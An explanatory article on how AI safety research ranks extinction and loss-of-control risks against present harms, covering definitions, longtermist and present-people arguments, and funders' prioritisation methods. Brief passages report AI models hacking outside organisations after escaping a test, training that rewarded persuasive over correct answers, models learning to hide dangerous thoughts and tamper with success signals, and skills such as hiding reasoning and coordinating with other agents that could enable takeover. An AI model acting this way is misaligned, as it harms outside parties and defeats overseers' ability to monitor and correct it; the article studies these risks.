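# How AI safety research prioritises existential and loss-of-control risks relative to other problems

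## The risks being compared and the terms used for them

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The field has limited money and people, so researchers have to rank the problems they work on. Many of the best-known give top priority to preventing human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some critics of this ranking work in the neighbouring field of AI ethics and want the harms that AI already does to come first. Other critics agree that the long-term future matters most but disagree about which threat to it deserves the most work.

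People on all sides of this dispute use "safety", "catastrophe", "control" and "priority" in several senses, and some of their apparent disagreements about risk are about what these words mean.

### AI safety and AI ethics

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of papers from ten AI conferences, defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. This research addresses the dangers of misaligned systems, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The study defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

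Some definitions of AI safety are wider. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the property of a system that avoids unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. By this definition, hospital software that treats Black patients worse is a safety failure, while a terrorist's use of a chatbot is a security problem because the terrorist intends the harm. Debates about priorities commonly use the narrower definition, which puts the terrorist's use of a chatbot under AI safety and the hospital software under AI ethics.

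AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*. AI safety grew out of writing by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated future AI with human-level or greater general ability as a possible threat to humanity's existence. It was later strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. AI ethics has older roots in the study of technology and society, and gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible damage. Silva cites face-analysis software with unequal error rates across demographic groups and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. AI ethics researchers gathered at their own conferences, chiefly the one on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

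Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe AI safety as concerned with control and AI ethics as concerned with justice. Suppose a hospital program ranks patients by how much their past treatment cost, and hospitals have historically spent less on Black patients. A safety researcher would tend to say that the designers gave the program the wrong objective, since cost is a poor measure of need. An ethics researcher would tend to ask why the spending was unequal, who approved the program and whether patients had any say. Both descriptions can be right, and the fields share some concerns, such as how to understand opaque models and how to keep people in charge of them. However, Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay inside one field.

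### Outcomes, causes and timing

The usual names for AI risks classify them in different ways, so one event can have several labels. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and catastrophe are outcomes, while misuse and misalignment are causes. Present harms share only the fact that they are already happening. Some writers treat loss of control as a cause of harm, and others treat it as a harm in itself.

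**Extinction and existential risk.** Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its chance of a desirable future. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. An AI system might cause premature extinction by, for example, taking over critical infrastructure and diverting resources people need to live.

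Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches full technological development, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. The *Existential risk* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. Bostrom also counts as "humanity" any intelligent life that originated on Earth, so on his definition the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by worthy successors need not be an existential catastrophe, though many people who worry about extinction would not accept that.

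**Permanent disempowerment** means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their future. For example, companies might hand their decisions to AI systems because rivals who do so move faster, and ministries and courts might follow, until no person has the skill or authority to take the decisions back. Everyone might still be healthy and well fed. Whether this also counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of a good future one thinks requires human choice.

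A **catastrophic risk** is a risk of very large harm that need not be permanent. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* gives the example of a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but which humanity could recover from. Definitions differ widely on how large the harm must be. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evded its developer's or user's control. An earlier analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly gives the figure as 100 people, so legislators revised the threshold. The world's population is about 80 million times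 the larger figure. A biased medical algorithm could injure far more than 50 people over several years and still fall outside the definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident of the listed kinds.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a typical definition of **loss of control**, in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, similarly requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It separates active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer exercise meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control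 from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as reasons for passive loss of control.

Other definitions of loss of control are less demanding. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without implying that the loss is permanent. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as in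 extinction. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, so their scale has no clear place for a world in which people survive without power.

A case from July 2026 shows how the definitions differ in practice. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* that models made by the AI company Anthropic had reached the open internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The incident was arguably loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, but not under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, since people could still stop the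 models.

A **misaligned** system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. The evaluators wanted correct answers but had in effect rewarded persuasive ones. This case was harmless, but safety researchers fear the same fault in a system with far greater ability and freedom to act.

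**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as when a criminal clones a voice to defraud a pensioner or a group asks a model for help with a biological weapon. Making AI systems more obedient doesn't solve this problem, because the system may already be doing exactly what its user asks.

**Present harms** include fraud, biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They can be serious, as the under-referral of Black patients shows. Some are also similar in kind to the feared future harms. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. This loss of skill is a present harm and a small instance of the dependence that passive loss of control would involve.

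Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to death, though people often assume it would when they don't separate causes from outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe; humanity might instead be marginalised indefinitely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) records the view that losing control is a psychological harm in itself, whatever follows. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world. Writers often imply that one leads to the other without explaining how.

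Extinction could happen without a misaligned system. A nuclear war could kill everyone with no AI involved. A model that follows instructions perfectly could help a group build a pathogen that killed everyone, which would be a case of misuse. People might also give up control on purpose. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways control could be lost.

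### Three meanings of "priority"

When someone calls a problem the top priority, they may mean that it is the largest, the most probable, or the one where the next dollar or researcher would do the most good. Economists would call this last sense priority at the margin. A different problem can rank first in each sense, as in the following invented case.

A regional safety office has $1 million left to spend and three dangers that might occur over the coming decade to consider: a dam collapse, a chemical plant explosion, and a severe flu outbreak in the region's care homes. The "expected deaths" from each danger are the number of people it would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens.

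| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Chance now | Expected deaths | Chance after spending $1 million | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.99% | 10 |
| Plant explosion | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 9% | 50 |
| Care-home outbreak | 200 | 90% | 180 | 80% | 20 |

The dam ranks first by size and by size multiplied by probability, while the outbreak ranks first by probability alone. But the million dollars would avert the most expected deaths at the plant, 50 compared with 20 in the care homes and 10 at the dam. The office may have already made the cheap repairs to the dam, leaving only expensive ones.

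The order at the margin is also the easiest to change. Suppose an inspector found a crack in the dam that could be sealed for $1 million, cutting the chance of collapse from 1% to 0.9%. Spending the money there would avert 100 expected deaths and move the dam from last place to first, even though the size of the risk would be the same and its probability would barely change.

Much writing on AI risk supplies only some of these numbers. Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects, including future generations), its severity and its probability. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, describes risk assessment as a way to understand the severity and likelihood of risks, and so to prioritise them. Neither supplies the last column of the table, which requires an estimate of how far a particular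 piece of work would lower the risk. For a danger that nobody has yet seen, that estimate may be less reliable than the estimate of its probability.

### Where a ranking becomes visible

Researchers rarely publish a ranked list of problems, so readers mostly have to infer their priorities from what they write and do. Philosophical arguments give reasons for a ranking but don't commit anyone to spending anything. Grants show where money went, which depends on who applied as well as what the funder thought important. Research agendas favour problems that someone can start working on. Public statements show what a group of people will sign together, which may be less than any one of them believes. Rules are more informative in one respect, because they attach duties to some harms and not others. Surveys record experts' views directly, but the answers depend on whether the question is about a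 risk's size, its probability or where additional money should go.

Counts of published papers include only work that researchers finished and reviewers accepted, and they depend on how the categories are defined. Silva used a language model to assign each paper to a single main class, and describes the definitions given to the model as the study's main design decision. A slight change in their wording could move a paper on racial bias in a powerful chatbot from one class to another.

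The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to a focus on risks from the most capable systems, where the evidence is most uncertain, and to a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The omission therefore does not necessarily mean that they consider these problems less important.

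## Two arguments for putting extinction first

There are two main arguments for ranking human extinction above other problems. The first counts everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives, while the second counts only the people alive now. A person can accept both, but they rest on different premises, and several well-known objections to the first don't apply to the second.

### The argument from vast stakes

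The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. After the first war, the survivors would need centuries to rebuild. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, even though it would kill only slightly more people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people a future civilisation could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If the civilisation used the stars' energy to run computers that simulate human minds, it could hold about 10^38. Bostrom didn't defend the exact figures and said their huge size is what matters.

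Bostrom argued that these numbers are a reason to put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, even though every year of delay wastes a year of starlight. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

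About a decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom showed that the argument doesn't need space travel or simulated minds. Suppose that humanity never leaves Earth, that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and that a billion people live on it at any time, each for about a century. That makes 10^16 future lives. Now suppose that a project lowers the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, which is a probability of one in 100 million:

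10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

By this calculation, the project is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for people who want to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule, arguing that some futures without a catastrophe could be far better than others.

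The sum depends on five premises:

1. Humanity could have a very long future, with a huge number of people whose lives are mostly worth living.
2. It is a loss if those people never exist.
3. A distant life counts as much as a present one, and additional lives don't become less valuable as their number grows.
4. People today can change the probability of extinction, and if humanity escapes extinction now, it will probably get the long future.
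5. The right way to compare actions is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, even when the probability is minute.

Beckstead defends the ethical premises on this list in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. People who accept the list will usually be longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

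Bostrom thought the conclusion could still hold if the premises were weakened somewhat, such as by giving later lives slightly less weight. But it may hold only if the reduction is very small. If a life loses 1% of its weight for each year of delay, the entire future of a steady population counts for about as much as its next 100 years would at full weight. Economists commonly discount the future by several per cent a year, though partly for reasons unrelated to how much a later person matters.

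The argument supports AI safety research only if AI is among the larger existential risks or the easiest to reduce. The philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts the argument, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the chance from climate change at only about one in 1,000 and from natural causes such as asteroids at one in 10,000, and thought that misaligned AI and engineered pandemics made up much of the remaining risk.

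### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's calculation assumes that avoiding extinction once secures all 10^16 lives, but humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, calculated how much difference this makes, starting from a simple model of Ord's.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by v and adding them up gives the expected value of the future:

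v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. People who get through it have this century, worth v, plus the future beyond it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. So the project adds:

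f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. When the danger is high, removing a given fraction of it raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by more, but there is also less future to save, since humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of it would be worth only one century.

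If each century has a billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this century is worth 5 billion expected lives, rather than the 10^16 in Bostrom's calculation. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Measuring the cut in percentage points instead of fractions doesn't help. Going from 20% to 19% adds a twentieth of a century's value, while going from 2% to 1% adds half a century's, so pessimism about the risk makes the work look less valuable. Thorstad also considered that later centuries may be better or more populous. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century, which is still not astronomical.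 In the original model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

Unusually for a critic, Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that possible people count, that distant lives count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He disputes only the inference that surviving now means having a long future.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall to a very low level if people learn to manage it. Surviving the dangerous period would then secure a long future. The reply works only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. The table, which uses figures from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human life, if the risk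 is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, because they will probably have a long life if they survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

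One reason suggested for such a large fall in risk is that humanity will become wiser, but proponents haven't explained how this would cut the risk many times over. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as some have done on reducing pollution. Thorstad objects that the danger comes mainly from technology rather than consumption, and that safety spending can itself create dangerous technology. A third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity against asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth could presumably also take over a small settlement on Mars.

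He deliberately leaves out a fourth suggestion, the most important one here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, observes that superintelligence, unlike nuclear war or an asteroid, isn't a risk people would face anew every century. Either it is impossible or people need to survive its arrival only once. If they do, a benign superintelligence might also neutralise the other threats. This would greatly strengthen the AI safety researcher's case, because solving alignment would then remove the largest present danger and most of the later ones. But it assumes a lot. A single system strong enough to prevent every future catastrophe would also be strong enough to rule everyone permanently, and a bad permanent ruler is one of the existential catastrophes on Bostrom's list.

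However, someone who uses expected values doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the risk vanishes after this century, leaving the full billion years, or 10 million centuries. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. Its expected value is then 0.02 × 0.001 × 10 million, or 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model. So Thorstad's result doesn't refute the argument from vast stakes for someone who gives the time of perils even a small chance. But it does make the argument depend on an unlikely possibility with enormous value, which is what many people distrust about it.

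### Small chances, unknown effects and possible people

Suppose a government can either rescue a million people for certain or fund a project with a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction. By Bostrom's calculation, the project is 100 times better, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this readiness to bet everything on tiny chances "fanaticism". The worry is that supporters can always answer doubts about the project by replacing the estimate of 10^16 future lives with a larger one that includes people living around other stars, until the project outweighs any finite number of certain rescues.

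Defenders of the argument can answer that the relevant chances aren't so tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that, given the uncertainty, it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. That addresses the chance that the long future exists, but any one project may still have only a minute chance of securing it. It seems fair, though, to judge the effort as a whole. A single aircraft inspection almost never prevents a crash, yet nobody calls inspectors fanatics, because inspection as a whole saves many lives. The same defence works if AI safety research as a whole could cut the risk by a percentage point, but not if the whole field has only a one-in-100-million chance of making a difference.

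Another difficulty is that nobody can trace the effects of an action over a billion years. A research grant changes who meets whom, which children are born and which ideas spread, mostly in unpredictable ways. Defenders can reply that extinction is an exception because it's permanent, and preventing it leaves people alive to decide what happens next, whatever else is uncertain. This reply is good but incomplete, because one also has to know that the work lowers the risk. Ord himself thinks it would be a bad idea to research ways of deflecting asteroids, because people would be more likely to use them to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Similarly, if developers train an AI model to stop showing dangerous thoughts, it might learn to hide them.

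The deepest disagreement is about people who might never exist. If a couple decide not to have a child, most people don't think the child they could have had suffers a loss. On "person-affecting" views, something is bad only if it is bad for someone, so the victims of an extinction are the people it kills, not the 10^16 people who would never be born as a result.

In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only actual people count. Sudden extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He thought this loss was roughly comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who held this view should regard existential risk as "very important but not completely dominating". But he was treating extinction as one danger among others. If it is likely to happen within a few decades, someone who holds this view could still put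 it first.

### The argument from people alive now

The second argument is that AI will probably kill everyone soon unless people act, and that the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough to make preventing this the top priority, even without considering future generations.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on this danger for two decades, makes the case in five steps. MIRI first argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, and that systems as capable as people are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. Computers already surpass the best people at tasks such as Go, and their components switch at least 10 million times faster than neurons.

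Second, such systems will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. Stockfish has no feelings about winning, and the argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence having any.

Third, the goals will probably be wrong. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and they have no reliable way to give a system a particular goal or to check which goal it has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste used to help people eat well, but now it leads them to eat junk food.

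Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, and people both use resources and interfere. They might also die as a side effect, for example if rapidly growing industry made the planet too hot to live on. Developers couldn't fix the problem by trial and error, since the first serious failure might kill them. Fifth, MIRI argues that governments can prevent this by halting work on superintelligence worldwide. Its research leaders put the probability of extinction without an aggressive near-term policy response at "upward of 90%".

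Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less pessimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to 10 years will decide the outcome. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks a system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He considers these close to the skills AI companies deliberately train for. The 50% figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects his view that the basic disputes about AI will stay unresolved until it's too late. He wants a pause in development now.

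The sum for this argument is short. About 8 billion people are alive. If a project cuts the probability of their extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it saves:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives in expectation

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used the same reasoning when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He joined partly because he doesn't know how worried to be about extinction.

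Whether saving 800,000 expected lives should be the top priority depends on the cost and on what else the money could do. US regulators generally value a life at $10 million when assessing safety measures. By that standard, the cut of 0.01 percentage points would justify spending up to $8 trillion. But suppose a health charity could save lives for $5,000 each, and could expand to save 800,000 people at that rate. This would cost $4 billion, so the AI project would have to cost less than that to be a better use of the money. For the same cut in risk, Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives gives a trillion expected lives. On the first argument, an AI project could therefore cost over a million times more than the second argument allows and still be a better use of the money than the charity.

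In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a society should spend if it cares only about its present members. He starts from a value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of national income every year, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1% of national income a year. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calls the central conclusion "incontrovertible" given experts' forecasts. Most of the uncertainty is in those forecasts and in what the spending would achieve.

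Several objections to Bostrom's argument don't apply here. The victims are all alive already, so the argument doesn't depend on whether merely possible people count. Discounting the future by a few per cent a year changes little when the deaths might come within 10 years, and nobody has to predict events a billion years away. Thorstad grants that benefits to people alive today might justify some work on existential risk, and that his models do little to challenge this justification. High risk in later centuries would shorten humanity's future, but it wouldn't reduce the 8 billion deaths that extinction would cause now.

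Two objections still apply, in a weaker form. First, work meant to reduce the risk over the next decade could increase it. Second, although a chance of one in 10,000 is much less extreme than one in 100 million, a single researcher's chance of changing the outcome may be far lower than both.

The second argument also supports a somewhat different ranking from the first. For someone who counts only the living, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as the war that kills everyone, because it kills 7.92 billion people instead of 8 billion. An engineered pandemic that left a few survivors would therefore deserve nearly as much attention as extinction, if it were equally likely and preventable. Permanent disempowerment might rank much lower because it need not kill anyone, whereas under the first argument it can be almost as bad as extinction.

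Counting only people alive today doesn't guarantee a cautious policy. Most of them will die of ageing or disease if technology stays as it is, and superintelligence might cure both. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 1,000 years. Building it would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of death were above 96%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops models of this kind and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. It finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", though in many cases the models favour a brief pause just before full deployment. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he was exploring one moral view, and that it isn't the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician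 Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

### What the second argument owes to probabilities

Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning can put extinction first even if its probability is very low. The argument based on people alive now works only if the probability is substantial, and well-informed people disagree widely about how likely extinction is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that 10% over 20 years is a reasonable figure, and at another time that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%.

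Extinction would happen only once, so no record of past cases can settle how likely it is. The estimates come from judging arguments like MIRI's, and small differences at each step compound. Suppose extinction requires four things: someone builds superintelligence soon, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are wrong, and it kills everyone as a result. A person who gives each step a 98% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the chance of extinction at 92%. At 80% per step the result is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. MIRI's leaders are close to certain at every step because they think many different routes lead to extinction. In their view, most goals a superintelligence could have would be bad for people, so not knowing which one it would have does little to lower the risk.

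Some critics reject the first steps of MIRI's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting in it as a separate species would. If the comparison holds, those steps fail, and 8 billion lives are not at stake in the way MIRI claims.

The same two critics have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy with their standard of evidence, since shared scientific norms let people with different hunches agree on something. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning a scientific consensus took about 80 years to form. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve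 alignment* reports that Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Waiting for a consensus means deciding too late if he is even approximately right, but acting on his estimate could give up large benefits for nothing if he is wrong.

The size of the risk also limits how much anyone can reduce it. If the chance of extinction from AI were one in a million, eliminating it would save 8,000 expected lives, and a cut of 0.01 percentage points would be impossible. If the chance is 50%, cutting it by a hundredth, to 49.5%, saves 40 million expected lives. Pessimism therefore strengthens the second argument, but in Thorstad's simple model it adds nothing to the first.

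But a high risk isn't necessarily one that researchers can reduce. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would find a working solution, partly because too few people could recognise one. It therefore wants a worldwide ban before anything else. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute that Gowers advises, also expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. He left mathematical research to work on AI safety anyway, because he thinks the problem needs as many people as possible.

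## How funders rank problems by scale, neglect and tractability

A foundation that considers extinction the worst possible outcome may still not know whether to spend its next million dollars on AI safety, malaria control or the prevention of nuclear war. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, and the career adviser 80,000 Hours chose to prioritise AI by estimating how much good one more dollar or worker would do. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

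### The three factors

The method considers a problem's scale, its tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability") and its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these into three questions. How good would it be to solve the problem? What fraction of it would people solve if they doubled the resources? How many resources does it already get? *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the units in which the factors multiply:

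good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. In an invented example, a donor has $1 million to give to one of two problems.

| Problem | Good done per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | Current funding | Increase from $1 million | Good done |
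|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 0.2 | $100 million | 1% | 20 units |
| B | 10 units | 0.5 | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.5 units |
| A, after its funding grows | 100 units | 0.2 | $1 billion | 0.1% | 2 units |

At first the donor does 40 times as much good by giving to A as by giving to B. If other donors then raise A's funding to $1 billion, the same gift does only a tenth as much good as before, even though A is just as serious a problem. If A's funding reached $4 billion, a gift to either would do the same amount of good. The case for giving a field more money therefore weakens as people become persuaded of its importance and fund it.

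This result assumes that each 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem, however large the field is. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in about this way, because people take the best opportunities first. A young research field might do better for a while, if early work produces tools and trained people that make later work more productive. But to offset a tenfold rise in funding, A's tractability would have to rise tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.

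In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each factor, with two extra points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores. A problem that gets $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that gets $1 billion scores 4. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points. Even A's original 40-fold lead over B comes to only 3.2 points.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires forecasting what research will achieve. A high score for neglect can also be misleading, because people may have good reason to avoid a problem. 80,000 Hours points out that few people work on preventing ageing partly because many scientists think it very hard. If MIRI is right that even a crash programme on alignment would probably fail, people could have the same reason to avoid alignment research.

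A problem's scale depends on moral views, especially on how much weight future generations get. 80,000 Hours scores scale mainly by the effect on those generations, and its table equates a 1% reduction in extinction risk with saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Someone who counts only people alive now would get a much smaller figure. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives, or about 3 billion years of life if each person has 40 years left, but this would be a one-time gain rather than an annual one. 80,000 Hours calls such conversions extremely uncertain and invites people with other values to substitute their own.

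### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

In a brief investigation published in 2015, Open Philanthropy considered it plausible that computers would match people at most or all mental tasks sometime this century. The investigation is now listed as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, announced that AI would be a major priority. He discussed the problem's scale, neglect and tractability in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*.

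On importance, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the effects to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. He considered the risk important because the possible disaster was so large, which is much closer to Bostrom's reasoning than to MIRI's near-certainty of doom.

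Karnofsky ranked lost jobs and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and to do less extreme damage. He also thought they were somewhat less neglected than misuse and accidents. He said this could easily change as Open Philanthropy learned more.

Karnofsky found AI risk highly neglected. The few organisations working on it were mostly connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk had funded a grant programme but was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory at the time. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

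His biggest reservation had been about tractability. He had thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took the 20-year possibility seriously, and partly because researchers described technical problems they could start on immediately, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that measures its success. He also thought that even failed projects would increase the number of people who understood the subject.

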